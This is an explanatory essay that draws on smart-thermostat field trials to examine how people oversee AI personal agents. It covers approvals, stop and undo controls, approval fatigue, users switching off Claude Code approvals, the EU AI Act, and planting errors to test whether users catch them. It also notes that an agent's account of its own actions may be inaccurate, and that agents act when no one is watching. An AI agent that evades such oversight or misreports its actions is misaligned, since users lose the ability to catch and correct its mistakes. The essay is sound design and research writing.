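One button programmed the chosen schedule into the thermostat. Another opened a page where residents could edit the schedule and see how their edits changed the estimated saving. If they did nothing, they kept their existing schedule.

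Eight of the 13 households accepted a suggestion, and four of those edited it first. The coached group saved 4.7% more energy than the manual group and 12.4% more than the automatic group. This implies that the homes with Nest's automation used roughly 8% more energy than the homes whose residents did their own programming.

The energy figures are uncertain because energy use varies a lot between houses, and Yang and colleagues don't give a margin of error or say whether they assigned the homes at random. Nest also redesigned its schedule learning in November 2014, after the trial, so the 12.4% figure may not apply to later models.

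The evidence that the email changed people's schedules is stronger. Across the three groups, 15 homes had started with one temperature all day and night. All six in the coached group added energy-saving periods, while none of the other nine changed their schedules. If the coaching had made no difference, the chance that the six homes that changed would be the six coached ones would be about 1 in 5,000. The other nine had the same thermostat and monthly report, so a better device and information about past energy use were evidently not enough to change schedules.

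### Why people said yes, and why they said no

The suggestions led some people to test beliefs they might otherwise have kept. A man the researchers call Jim had grown up hearing that leaving the thermostat at one setting was most efficient. He chose High Comfort to see what would happen, and said he would be more likely to experiment again. Another man, Steven, shared Jim's belief and kept it. He accepted Super Energy Saver but edited it so the temperature stayed between 76°F and 78°F.

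Five households declined all the suggestions. Some already kept their homes at about 80°F and thought 88°F was extreme. A woman having hot flashes refused to let the bedroom get warmer at night. Two people said they were too busy, and one of them didn't remember getting the email.

ThermoCoach also took no account of pets, although 25 of the 36 homes had them. It sensed only people, and it suggested setting one house to 87°F when the people were out but the owner's rabbits were still inside. Because the system waited for her answer, she could refuse before the house got hot.

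People could accept a schedule without knowing what was in it. A woman called Liz thought hers worked well and never edited it. In the final interview, she learned that it had a setpoint of 83°F. She then remembered seeing that number on the thermostat and turning it down each time, without realizing that the schedule was the cause.

In another home, an error kept the chosen schedule from taking effect, and the household didn't find out until the final interview, about two months later. Five of the 13 homes had declined a new schedule, so this home must have been one of the eight that accepted, and perhaps only seven ran one.

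ThermoCoach gave people good control over the decision in August but much less help with checking the results. One man who chose the 10% option said he wouldn't believe the estimate until he saw figures for his actual savings. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the results afterward, adjusted for the weather.

### "Switch it, but tell me"

ThermoCoach sent its suggestions only once. In *Tariff Agent* (Alan, Costanza and colleagues, 2015), British participants used software that helped them pick an electricity tariff (a set of prices) for the following day. The software made a new decision every day, and participants could choose how much to delegate to it.

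The cheapest tariff depended on how much electricity a household would use. Suppose one tariff costs 20p a day plus 20p per kilowatt-hour, and another costs 80p a day plus 10p per kilowatt-hour. A household that uses 4 kilowatt-hours pays £1.00 on the first and £1.20 on the second. If it does several loads of laundry and uses 10, it pays £2.20 on the first and £1.80 on the second. The software used the previous day's consumption as its prediction, but people could enter their own.

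The tariffs were imaginary, but the researchers metered people's actual electricity use and subtracted the cost from a budget of £30 or £80. Participants received what was left as a shopping voucher. They could choose among three settings:

- **Ask first:** The software texts a suggestion and switches only if the person replies "Yes".
- **Switch and tell:** The software switches by itself and sends a text about it.
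- **Switch silently:** The software switches by itself and doesn't report the change.

Everyone started on "ask first".

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| People and length | 10 people, 14 days | 12 people, 42 days |
| Moved to "switch and tell" | 5 | 4 |
| Chose "switch silently" | 0 | 0 |
| Texted suggestions accepted | 66% of 15 | 38% of 139 |
| Visits to the main web page, per person per day | 2.0 | 0.8 |

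The acceptance rate was lower in the second trial, but it left out 49 suggestions that people accepted on the website before a text went out. Counting those, they accepted just over half. The two trials also involved different people and different tariffs, so the lower rate doesn't show that people grew less willing to follow the software.

In the second trial, visits to the website dropped sharply after the first week, but no one stopped taking part. On average, people opened the site or answered a text at least once every two and a half days.

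Nobody chose the silent setting. It let the software make the same decision as "switch and tell" but didn't send a text, which people found useful. One woman preferred getting a text because "this way I know and I feel in control". Their choice therefore doesn't show that they were unwilling to let the software decide.

### Did people improve the software's decisions?

Giving people the final say didn't lead to better choices overall. In the second trial, the software identified the cheapest tariff 65% of the time, while people ended up with it 61% of the time. One participant stopped correcting the software because he thought he would make just as many mistakes himself.

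People seem to have helped more when they told the software something it couldn't know. They entered their own predictions of the next day's electricity use 110 times, for instance because they planned to do laundry or expected guests, and 85 of these (77%) led to the right tariff. The comparison with 65% isn't entirely fair, since people chose when to enter a prediction and may have chosen days that were easy to predict. Still, it suggests that asking people whether tomorrow will be unusual could be more useful than asking them to approve a tariff.

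Some participants found even that question hard. One woman would plan to use the washing machine or cooker and then not use it. Another noticed too late that the software had chosen a tariff meant for a different level of use, so she put off her laundry to suit the tariff. She saved money by adapting to the software's decision, which is a weaker kind of control than changing it.

When the software chose badly, people mostly blamed themselves. One said he had "started trusting the machine more than I trusted myself". Alan and colleagues find this encouraging, because people who share the blame may keep working with a system instead of dropping it. But people who blame themselves also have little reason to question the software, which was wrong about a third of the time and used a deliberately crude method. Some participants believed it was learning their habits and would become more accurate,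 although it never used data more than a day old.

### Learning how much comfort is worth

Unlike a mistaken tariff choice, a mistaken heating decision makes people uncomfortable as well as costing them money. In *It is too Hot*, Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016) tested three thermostats in 30 British homes over four weeks in February and March 2015. The price of heating changed every half hour, between 5p and 35p per unit. Each household started with £100, paid for its heating from that, and kept the rest.

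All three designs lowered the setpoint as the price rose, using a straight line. For example, a household might want 20°C (68°F) at 5p and 17°C (63°F) at 35p, and the thermostat would then choose 18.5°C (65°F) at 20p. The designs differed in how they arrived at the line:

- **Manual:** Residents set the line themselves with four sliders.
- **Direct learning:** When someone pressed plus or minus, the software treated this as a clue about the household's preferences, adjusted the line, and showed the new setpoint. It might take several presses to move the setpoint by half a degree.
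- **Indirect learning:** The thermostat held whatever temperature the person chose for an hour, then returned to the learned line. The choice also changed the line.

*Save Money or Feel Cozy?* (Shann, Alan and colleagues, 2017) also reports a field experiment with a thermostat that learns heating preferences. Such a design is attractive because people don't have to work out how much a degree of warmth is worth to them. They change the temperature when they dislike it, and the software infers from those changes how they weigh cost against comfort.

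The 2015 trial showed little sign that learning reduced households' work. The table gives the average number of actions per household over the four weeks, with ten households in each group.

| Action | Manual | Direct learning | Indirect learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the setpoint on the main screen | 36.7 | 13.3 | 18.5 |
| Changed setpoints on the settings page | Not available | 6.4 | 2.5 |
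| Changed the schedule | 18.2 | 47.8 | 21.8 |
| Pressed "boost" for an hour of heating | 17.5 | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| All of these, per day | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Households with direct learning made almost two-thirds fewer setpoint changes on the main screen, but they changed their schedules much more often, so their total number of interventions was about the same. Alan and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the designs and no long-term change in how people used them. Habits varied so much between households that, with groups of ten, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

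Most people in all three groups said they were in control. One man was happy for the thermostat to take over as long as it was "very straightforward for me to override". Once people found an acceptable trade-off between cost and comfort, they rarely changed the sliders, but some adjusted the schedule every day. Their heating decisions depended not only on price but also on who was home, the weather, and whether someone was about to shower or cook.

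An antiques dealer accurately described how her thermostat learned, but it still heated the house when she didn't want it to, apparently because the price matched earlier times when she had liked it warm. "Hell no. It's too hot!" she said. Although she understood the thermostat, it had no way to record that the price wasn't why she had liked the house warm.

### Which of the Nest researchers' proposals have homes tested?

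In 2013, Yang and Newman made three proposals based on their interviews with Nest owners. Later trials tested parts of each.

**Exception flagging** lets people mark an unusual change that the thermostat should not learn from. The thermostat learns from all their other changes by default. Yang and Newman thought people might find it easier to identify exceptions afterward, but they weren't sure how or when to ask.

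The "boost" button in the British heating trial turned the heating on for an hour without affecting what the thermostat learned, and many participants used it for unusually cold mornings and other exceptions. But it could only add heat, so it would not have helped the Nest owner who wanted a cooler house during his daughter's visit. Every design in the trial had the button, so the results don't show whether it made the learning more accurate.

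**Incidental intelligibility** means giving people small pieces of explanation while they are doing something else. Yang and Newman argued that hardly anyone wants to study a thermostat, so people are more likely to read an explanation if it appears while they are changing the temperature.

After each press, the direct-learning thermostat showed the new setpoint and the estimated heating cost for the next 30 days. People with the indirect design were more likely to believe, wrongly, that their thermostat learned the times of day when they made changes. Two of those who misunderstood it were computer science PhD students. Seeing the result of each press may have helped people understand the direct-learning design, but this evidence comes from interviews with a few people in each group.

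**Constrained engagement** means that users give a system a little attention at chosen moments, instead of supervising it constantly or not at all. Yang and Newman thought the Nest had largely achieved this by being pleasant to use. The owners who were confident they had saved energy had mostly done so by checking the thermostat's records and changing the schedule themselves.

In ThermoCoach, the best test of this idea so far, a single email led eight of 13 households to choose a new schedule. The tariff software demanded more of people, texting them frequently for up to six weeks. In both trials, a message prompted people to act, so they didn't have to remember to check. The form of the message may matter too. Alan and colleagues cite an eight-month study of washing machines in 18 households, in which suggestions worked better by text than by email.

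### How often should a system ask?

Each question takes some attention, even if the answer is easy. In the second tariff trial, ten people received 139 suggestions over six weeks, or about one per person every three days, plus a daily report. Nobody called the messages intrusive, and everyone kept the daily reports even though they could have chosen weekly ones. But these were volunteers with money at stake, testing one system. If 20 devices in a home each sent a question every three days, the household would get about seven questions a day.

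A system can avoid these questions by treating inaction as approval. Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014), the company's account of its redesigned software, explains that the new version takes a lack of adjustments as a sign that people are satisfied with the temperature. This will often be right, but the system may learn the wrong preference if people made no adjustments because they didn't notice the temperature.

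Nest Labs tested the new software for six weeks in late summer. It told all participants that they were getting a new version, but gave half of them the old one. Those with the new software adjusted the temperature 8% less often (30.7 times versus 33.3) and edited their schedules 31% less often (1.2 times versus 1.7). The company concluded that the new schedules suited people better.

They may have, but fewer corrections don't prove it, and Nest Labs doesn't report how many people took part or how likely the differences were to be due to chance. The survey needed a comparison group because 36% of people who unknowingly still had the old software said they preferred the "new" version, compared with 46% of those who actually had it.

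Repeated corrections are a better reason for a system to ask about changing its schedule than the passage of time. Liz, who used ThermoCoach, suggested that it email people who keep overriding its schedule and offer them a revised one. If it had done this after three similar changes, she would have answered one question instead of turning down the same setting all summer. Some of these questions would be useless in a household whose routine changes every day, so users would need a way to decline further ones.

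This rule would miss mistakes that nobody corrects, such as cooling an empty house. To catch those, the system would have to compare its schedule with its sensor data and tell someone when the two don't match. Yang and colleagues propose such a check, which would offer new suggestions when a household's pattern of coming and going changes. ThermoCoach didn't include one, so the trial didn't measure how many people would act on such a message.

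Some tasks need a person however well the software works. In *Doing the Laundry with Agents*, Costanza, Fischer and colleagues spent a month testing software that helped ten people book their washing for times when electricity was cheaper. The software could compare prices that changed every 15 minutes, but someone still had to load the machine.

### Who benefits if people do nothing?

Many people won't answer a question, so the designer also has to decide what happens when they don't. That decision can have a large effect. In the Canadian experiment with utility events, power use fell about five times as much when the automation acted by default.

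ThermoCoach's default was cautious, so people who missed the email kept their usual schedule, even if it wasted energy. If High Comfort had started automatically, the two busy households might have saved money without doing anything. But the owner of the rabbits might also have missed the email, and nobody would have been home to notice the heat. When the designer doesn't know who or what is in the house, it makes sense to apply small, reversible changes by default and require approval for larger ones.

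Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) describes a feature that adjusts scheduled temperatures in small steps over several weeks. The company reports that the resulting schedules use 5–10% less heating and cooling on average. Residents can change the temperatures back at any time. Small steps are less likely to make residents uncomfortable, but they are also harder to notice, so the option to undo them protects residents less than it would after a sudden change.

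That matters less when the household benefits, as with a lower energy bill. But if an electricity supplier ran the tariff software, it could set the software to choose whichever tariff earned the supplier the most. People who checked would switch away, and those who trusted the default would pay more. Participants in the tariff trials evidently saw this risk. When asked who should run such a system, many preferred the government or an independent body. One woman wanted "somebody who has got no vested interest in what tariff it is".

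### Should overriding be as easy as possible?

Before she got a Nest, a woman in Texas found her thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer instead of raising the temperature. For her, easier control meant more comfort and less wasted cooling. A Nest owner in Massachusetts could easily turn up the heat from bed with his iPad, but he suspected that playing with the thermostat so much had cost him an extra $300.

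Brandon and colleagues blamed this kind of behavior for the missing savings in California, although their evidence didn't establish it. Nest Labs found a related problem in early trials, where people given a ready-made schedule tended to adjust it so much that it used more energy than one they would have built from scratch. They were also unhappy when the thermostat saved energy by choosing a temperature they had never set. ThermoCoach proposed unfamiliar temperatures too, but more than half of the households accepted a suggestion, perhaps because nothing changed until they agreed.

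It is usually better to make an override easy but temporary than to make it harder, which would protect a household's plans but harm anyone who is cold or ill. The British "boost" button took one press and the boost ended after an hour, so forgetting about it did little harm. One participant used it to put the heating on whenever the price fell to 5p, which may have used more energy but was sensible at that price.

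## What do the findings imply for overseeing AI agents in daily life?

People in the home studies were good at correcting problems they could feel, such as a hot bedroom, but poor at catching those they couldn't, such as an air conditioner cooling an empty house. An AI agent carries out tasks by operating other programs on a person's behalf, and much of what it does has no effect the person can feel. If people supervise agents the way they supervise thermostats, a stop button will protect them from only some mistakes. This is an inference, because most of the direct evidence on how people supervise agents comes from one company's coding tool.

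### What personal agents do

OpenAI launched personal agents called dots on September 29, 2026. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements among their jobs. Between requests, a dot reads the connected apps and looks for ways to help, using tools that can't change anything. In an OpenAI example that Reynar repeats, a tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved.

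Meta's agent, Muse, came out in the United States the same month. It can connect to email, calendars, payments, health, shopping and smart-home functions, according to ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop*. Users choose which apps it can access. The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe-powered checkout* reports that Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back when it needs approval. It also makes unprompted suggestions, such as a shopping list based on a saved recipe.

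Language models can also control smart homes, though not equally well for every kind of task. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test from a team that includes the appliance maker Midea, gave 13 models 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. The best model overall, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, carried out 94–95% of simple commands, depending on the test setup. It completed only 64–71% of tasks that required a lasting rule, such as turning on the hall lights whenever a sensor detects motion. Newer models may do better, but this pattern makes oversight harder because people notice right away when a command turns on the wrong device, but may not discover a faulty hall-light rule until someone gets up at night.

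### Approving, stopping and undoing

Both companies rely heavily on checks before an agent acts. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users can choose what a dot does on its own, review its work, and pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "Custom Rules", where users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts.

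When ChatGPT needs permission to act through a connected app, the user may have up to four choices, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. They can refuse, allow the action once, allow it along with future low-risk actions in the same account, or always allow actions of that kind. These choices let people distinguish an exception from a standing permission, which the first Nest made difficult. But they only set how much freedom the agent has. If a user makes one email more formal before approving it, the choice of permission doesn't show whether the next one should be formal too.

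Purchases get a stricter check. OpenAI's release notes for November 13, 2026 introduce a wallet for dots, initially for some US Pro subscribers. Before a dot pays, the user reviews the seller, items, total and card, then confirms with a method such as a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI warns that this approval doesn't confirm the order and tells users to check with the seller.

Muse has a second program, Sentinel, that allows each action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* reports that purchases and emails can require explicit approval, and that users can adjust how proactive Muse is. Gear Live (2026) reports that Meta also promises an audit trail of Muse's actions.

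Stopping an agent is easy for someone who is watching it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent operates a web browser that users can take over, and OpenAI advises them to stop a task immediately if something seems suspicious. It also warns against open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." But an agent that works around the clock is most useful to people who aren't watching it, and OpenAI promotes dots for delivering finished work "sometimes before you even think to ask."

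Undo is the weakest of the three controls because it often depends on somebody else. Muse pays through Link, a checkout service from the payments company Stripe. The Paypers reports that Link's protections include free returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. If a shop doesn't accept Link, Stripe issues a single-use card limited to the purchase the user approved. These protections can't undo an email that the recipient has already read.

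### How far does the comparison with thermostats go?

The comparison between smart homes and AI agents is strongest for defaults. In the Canadian experiment, most households went along with the default, whichever it was. There is no obvious reason to expect people to be more diligent with an agent that files their receipts. Control over a shared agent will probably be unequal too, since the account owner decides what it can do. A company can also take that control away, as Xcel's customers in Colorado discovered.

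The comparison between smart homes and AI agents is weakest for what happens after a mistake. People notice when a bedroom overheats, and if nobody fixes the schedule, they feel it again the next day. Turning the dial back takes almost no effort. Suppose instead that an agent declines a wedding invitation for a woman because her calendar still shows a work trip that her employer has canceled. She feels no discomfort that would alert her to the mistake. An apology within the hour would have fixed it, but she finds out two months later, after the couple has given her seat to someone else.

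People are more likely to notice a mistake that repeats. If a thermostat makes the same mistake every day and its owner has a 10% chance of noticing on any given day, she has about a 96% chance of noticing within a month. The declined invitation may give her only one chance. Even the 96% is an overestimate, because it assumes that each day brings an independent chance to notice. One Nest owner's "Away" limit had probably been wrong for about a year before an interviewer asked him to look.

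Agents can also hold a conversation, which the thermostats in these studies could not. An agent can ask whether the cooler temperature is only for the daughter's visit, and it can explain why it turned the heating down if someone asks.

An agent's questions may turn out to be more useful than its explanations. One of the office workers in Tullio's study fitted correct explanations into a mistaken theory. An agent's explanation may not even be correct, since the language model generates it in much the same way as the rest of its output. If the woman wants to know what happened to her invitation, her sent folder is better evidence than the agent's account.

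### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. It analyzed millions of interactions with the company's models, including many in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can turn these requests off.

Among people who signed up after September 19, 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's summary. A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and its next stop.

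According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users have moved away from checking every step and instead intervene when something seems unusual. That may be right, but interruptions could also rise without people becoming more vigilant, because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop a bad action by refusing it and have to interrupt instead. The median turn also lasts 45 seconds, which leaves little time to intervene. By January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns had grown to more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

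Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, by a ratio of two to one according to AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*. A thermostat that asked questions might have spared several Nest owners weeks of guessing. However, an agent asks only when its software registers some uncertainty, so questions don't help when it is wrong but registers none.

The experienced users are an unusual group. Anthropic published the study in February 2026, about five months after the first of these users signed up, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the tool had probably left by then, which is the same problem that dropouts cause in thermostat data. Most users presumably also knew something about software and could test a program by running it, which isn't possible with a message to a landlord.

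People seem much more willing to change this default than the ones on their thermostats. In Ontario, 72% of the thermostats ended on the energy-saving setting they started with. Part of the shift in Claude Code may come from users setting it up to suit them as they learn what it can do, as acknowledged in the text reposted by The Greek Courier (2026). Approval requests are also a nuisance many times in a session, so people have a reason to look for the setting. They may therefore keep a cautious default only as long as it doesn't interrupt them too often.

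Another weakness, found in independent research, is that people easily put too much trust in plans that merely look plausible. For *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people work with a simulated daily assistant on six kinds of task, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The assistant proposed a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. The arrangement worked well when the plan was good and people were involved where necessary in carrying it out. When people trusted a flawed plan, paying closer attention alone wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because they had read the plan and misjudged it.

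### What does a 93% approval rate mean?

Anthropic has also reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, cites the figure to warn people considering Muse, and repeats Anthropic's view that approving so many requests leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention.

Researchers can't tell from the approval rate alone whether a user is paying attention. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 requests, of which the user ought to refuse 70. An attentive user who refuses exactly those 70 approves 93% of the requests. A careless user who refuses 70 at random has the same approval rate but would catch only about five of the bad requests on average. To tell the two users apart, researchers would need to know which requests were bad.

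People do turn down proposals they understand. Five of the 13 ThermoCoach households declined every suggested schedule, and participants in the longer British tariff trial accepted only a little over half of the software's suggestions. A hotel booking with a price and a date is easier to judge than a line of code, so users of personal agents may examine requests more closely than programmers do. But the tariff participants got a suggestion by text only about once every three days, while an agent that manages an inbox could make several requests in a single morning.

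### What are the chances of correcting a mistake?

A person corrects a mistake only if they notice it, understand it, act on it in time, and succeed in reversing it. The overall chance is the product of the four:

chance of correction = noticed × understood, once noticed × acted on, once understood × reversed, once acted on

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent. The inputs below are invented to show how the calculation works.

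| | Bedroom too hot | Agent sends a wrong email |
|---|---|---|
| Person notices | 90% | 10% |
| Understands | 80% | 80% |
| Acts in time | 80% | 80% |
| Reversal works | 95% | 50% |
| Chance of correction | 55% | 3.2% |

If the agent's maker could raise any one of the email figures by ten percentage points, raising the chance of noticing would help most. Raising it from 10% to 20% would double the chance of correction, from 3.2% to 6.4%. A ten-point improvement in understanding or prompt action would raise the chance of correction to 3.6%, and the same improvement in reversal would raise it to 3.8%.

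When numbers are multiplied, adding a fixed amount to the smallest one always increases the product most. So the calculation shows only that noticing is the place to start when errors are nearly invisible, not that it is the main obstacle in real life. If an agent buys a nonrefundable plane ticket and the traveler sees the charge at once, the number for reversal is the smallest, and another alert would help little.

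The calculation also shows why asking before an action can be worthwhile. Refusing to send an email always works, so the last figure rises from 50% to 100%. With the other inputs unchanged, asking first works better than correcting afterward if the person spots more than 5% of the bad emails when asked. That is a low threshold, but someone who clicks through hundreds of requests could still fall below it, and each request takes time even when the email is fine.

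### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

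This overlaps with most of the conditions for control at home, but it seldom applies there because few home systems are high-risk. A system is generally high-risk if the Act lists its use, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. It is also high-risk if it is, or protects the safety of, a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment. A system that books a trip or adjusts a living room's temperature meets neither condition.

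Some household systems come closer to qualifying. The list includes safety components in the supply of electricity and heating, which might cover some of the software utilities use to protect the grid. AI that handles safety functions in a gas boiler could qualify under the product rules. But the Act doesn't impose an organization's duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a father who runs the family's heating through an agent has no legal duty to supervise it.

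The high-risk rules aren't in force yet either. They were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The law may still influence agents it doesn't cover, since companies often use one design for many purposes. Chandra and Navneet (2025) point out in *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI* that the Act sets out broad principles, but designers lack practical patterns for applying them to household AI.

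### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that they rely on people to do things that research suggests they can't do reliably, such as recognizing when an algorithm is wrong. Green argued that an agency can then adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that an official will check it, and that the official takes the blame when the check fails. Green proposes that agencies justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before putting the plan to public review.

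Consumer agents could produce a similar false assurance without any law. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* notes that OpenAI's browser agent required confirmation before "consequential actions", but the company left users to weigh the risks of giving it their information. Someone who carefully checks 20 requests and then approves a bad one without checking has formally agreed to the mistake. Many people might blame themselves, as participants in the British tariff trial mostly did when the software chose badly.

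Green's argument may apply less at home, because Green was writing about officials who check an algorithm's judgments of other people, often with little more information than the algorithm has. At home, the overseer is usually the person the decision affects. Someone who feels cold has information that the thermostat lacks, and in Ontario people's overrides appear to have fully undone the adjustments they disliked. Article 14 also requires systems to be designed so that human oversight is effective, not just that a human be present.

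This is a good argument for keeping overrides wherever the person knows more than the software, but not for relying on the same woman to catch a payment sent to the wrong account. Nobody can tell whether a design makes oversight effective without measuring how often people catch mistakes, which is close to what Green asked for.

### Designing for mistakes people won't notice

Researchers have tested parts of the advice below in homes, but not with commercial personal agents, so applying it to them is an inference.

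When nobody answers, an agent should do whatever is easiest to reverse. The Canadian results suggest that defaults usually stand, and software can lack relevant information, as when ThermoCoach didn't know that a household had rabbits at home. An agent could save an email as a draft or hold a hotel room that is free to cancel. Some products already work roughly this way. Dots have read-only access while they look for ways to help, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business* says that these agents ask by default before they change anything in a connected app.

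The opposite danger is asking about everything, which may be why Claude Code users turn approvals off. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* recommends giving the company's agent standing permission to read but approving riskier steps by hand, especially deletions. By the same logic, agents would need approval only for acts that cost a lot, reach other people or can't be reversed. Grouping questions may also help. The home system that Yu and colleagues built has residents review the whole plan once, uses conservative settings when it has no evidence of their preferences, and flags uncertain choices. This saves effort, but *Plan-Then-Execute* shows that people may approve a plan because it reads well.

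Some limits on AI agents should work without anyone having to notice an error. A commentary in Fortune (2026) proposes that an online shop check each purchase against a signed record of what the user has authorized. If the user has banned purchases, the sale would fail even if the agent had access to the account.

People need to receive records of what an agent has done without having to look for them. Owners in four of nine Nest households learned that their thermostats weren't doing what they thought only when researchers asked them to look, although the information had been available all along. People will probably overlook an audit trail in a menu too. In the tariff trials, nobody turned off the messages reporting what the software had done, so a short regular summary seems better. It could list the messages an agent has sent, the money it has spent and the rules it has changed, and leave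 out the hundreds of pages it has read. In a shared home it should also show who gave each instruction, which might have helped Louise and Henry, in the British trial, discover that they were overriding each other.

A delay can make an otherwise irreversible action reversible. If an agent holds a routine email for an hour and tells the user it is waiting, the user can cancel it until the hour is up. An urgent reply can't wait that long, so the user also needs a way to send it at once. The "boost" button on the British thermostats applied a similar idea to overrides.

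An agent should also find out whether a correction is meant to last. The Nest that learned a cooler temperature from one family visit treated an exception as a preference. Asking after every edit would annoy users, so an agent could wait to ask until the user has made much the same change two or three times. Standing permissions may also remain in force after the user stops wanting them. Mistral advises users to revisit theirs periodically, but almost two-thirds of the California ecobee homes fell into a group that showed no sign of returning to its settings. Permissions that expire after a few months would prompt people to decide again.

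Finally, people need a control that works when the agent or its connection doesn't. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) connected language models to Home Assistant, free software for running household devices. They had a language model generate 50 test scenarios about failures, including power cuts, cloud outages and broken network connections, and checked each one by hand. Their agents relied on models on outside servers, after an attempt to run some locally hit memory limits. An agent set up like that can't help during an internet outage, so the house still needs switches that work offline.

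For an agent that runs entirely in the cloud, the nearest equivalent to a wall switch is a control held by someone else. A user who can't reach the agent's app could still cut off its email access through the email provider or have the bank freeze the card it uses. As the Colorado lockout showed, a local control protects people only if the company can't disable it remotely, or can do so only in emergencies that the user has clearly agreed to.

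### Testing whether anyone is watching

The most informative test would be to plant errors and count how many of them users catch. Airports already do this by adding fake images of weapons to the X-ray scans that baggage screeners examine. An agent's maker could recruit volunteers, tell them that some approval requests will contain mistakes, and have the agent occasionally propose a meeting on the wrong day or a purchase in the wrong size. The software would block these planted actions even if the user approved them.

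If people caught 40 of 100 planted errors, the detection rate would be 40%, give or take about ten percentage points. Researchers would also need to count how many correct requests people refused, because someone who refuses everything catches every error. Volunteers who know about the test will probably pay more attention than usual and so catch more errors than they would in daily life.

Planted errors should include some that the agent never asks the user about, such as a wrong entry in its weekly summary. Testing only the approval screen would repeat the weakness of thermostat logs, which record the changes people make but not the problems they never discover. It would also help to measure whether people who notice an error manage to correct it, since a user might spot a wrong date but be unable to find the cancel button.

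Makers could also learn a lot from their existing records if they reported them in more detail. A single approval rate for an agent could combine thousands of harmless calendar entries with a few large payments, much as the Canadian utility's overall opt-out rate mixed thermostats with water heaters. It would be more useful to report separate rates for messages, purchases and lasting rules, and the number of people who turned approvals off or stopped using the agent.

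A company could also test the effect of the default by assigning it at random, which was not done in Ontario. Half of new users might start with an agent that asks before sending messages and half with one that sends them and reports afterward.
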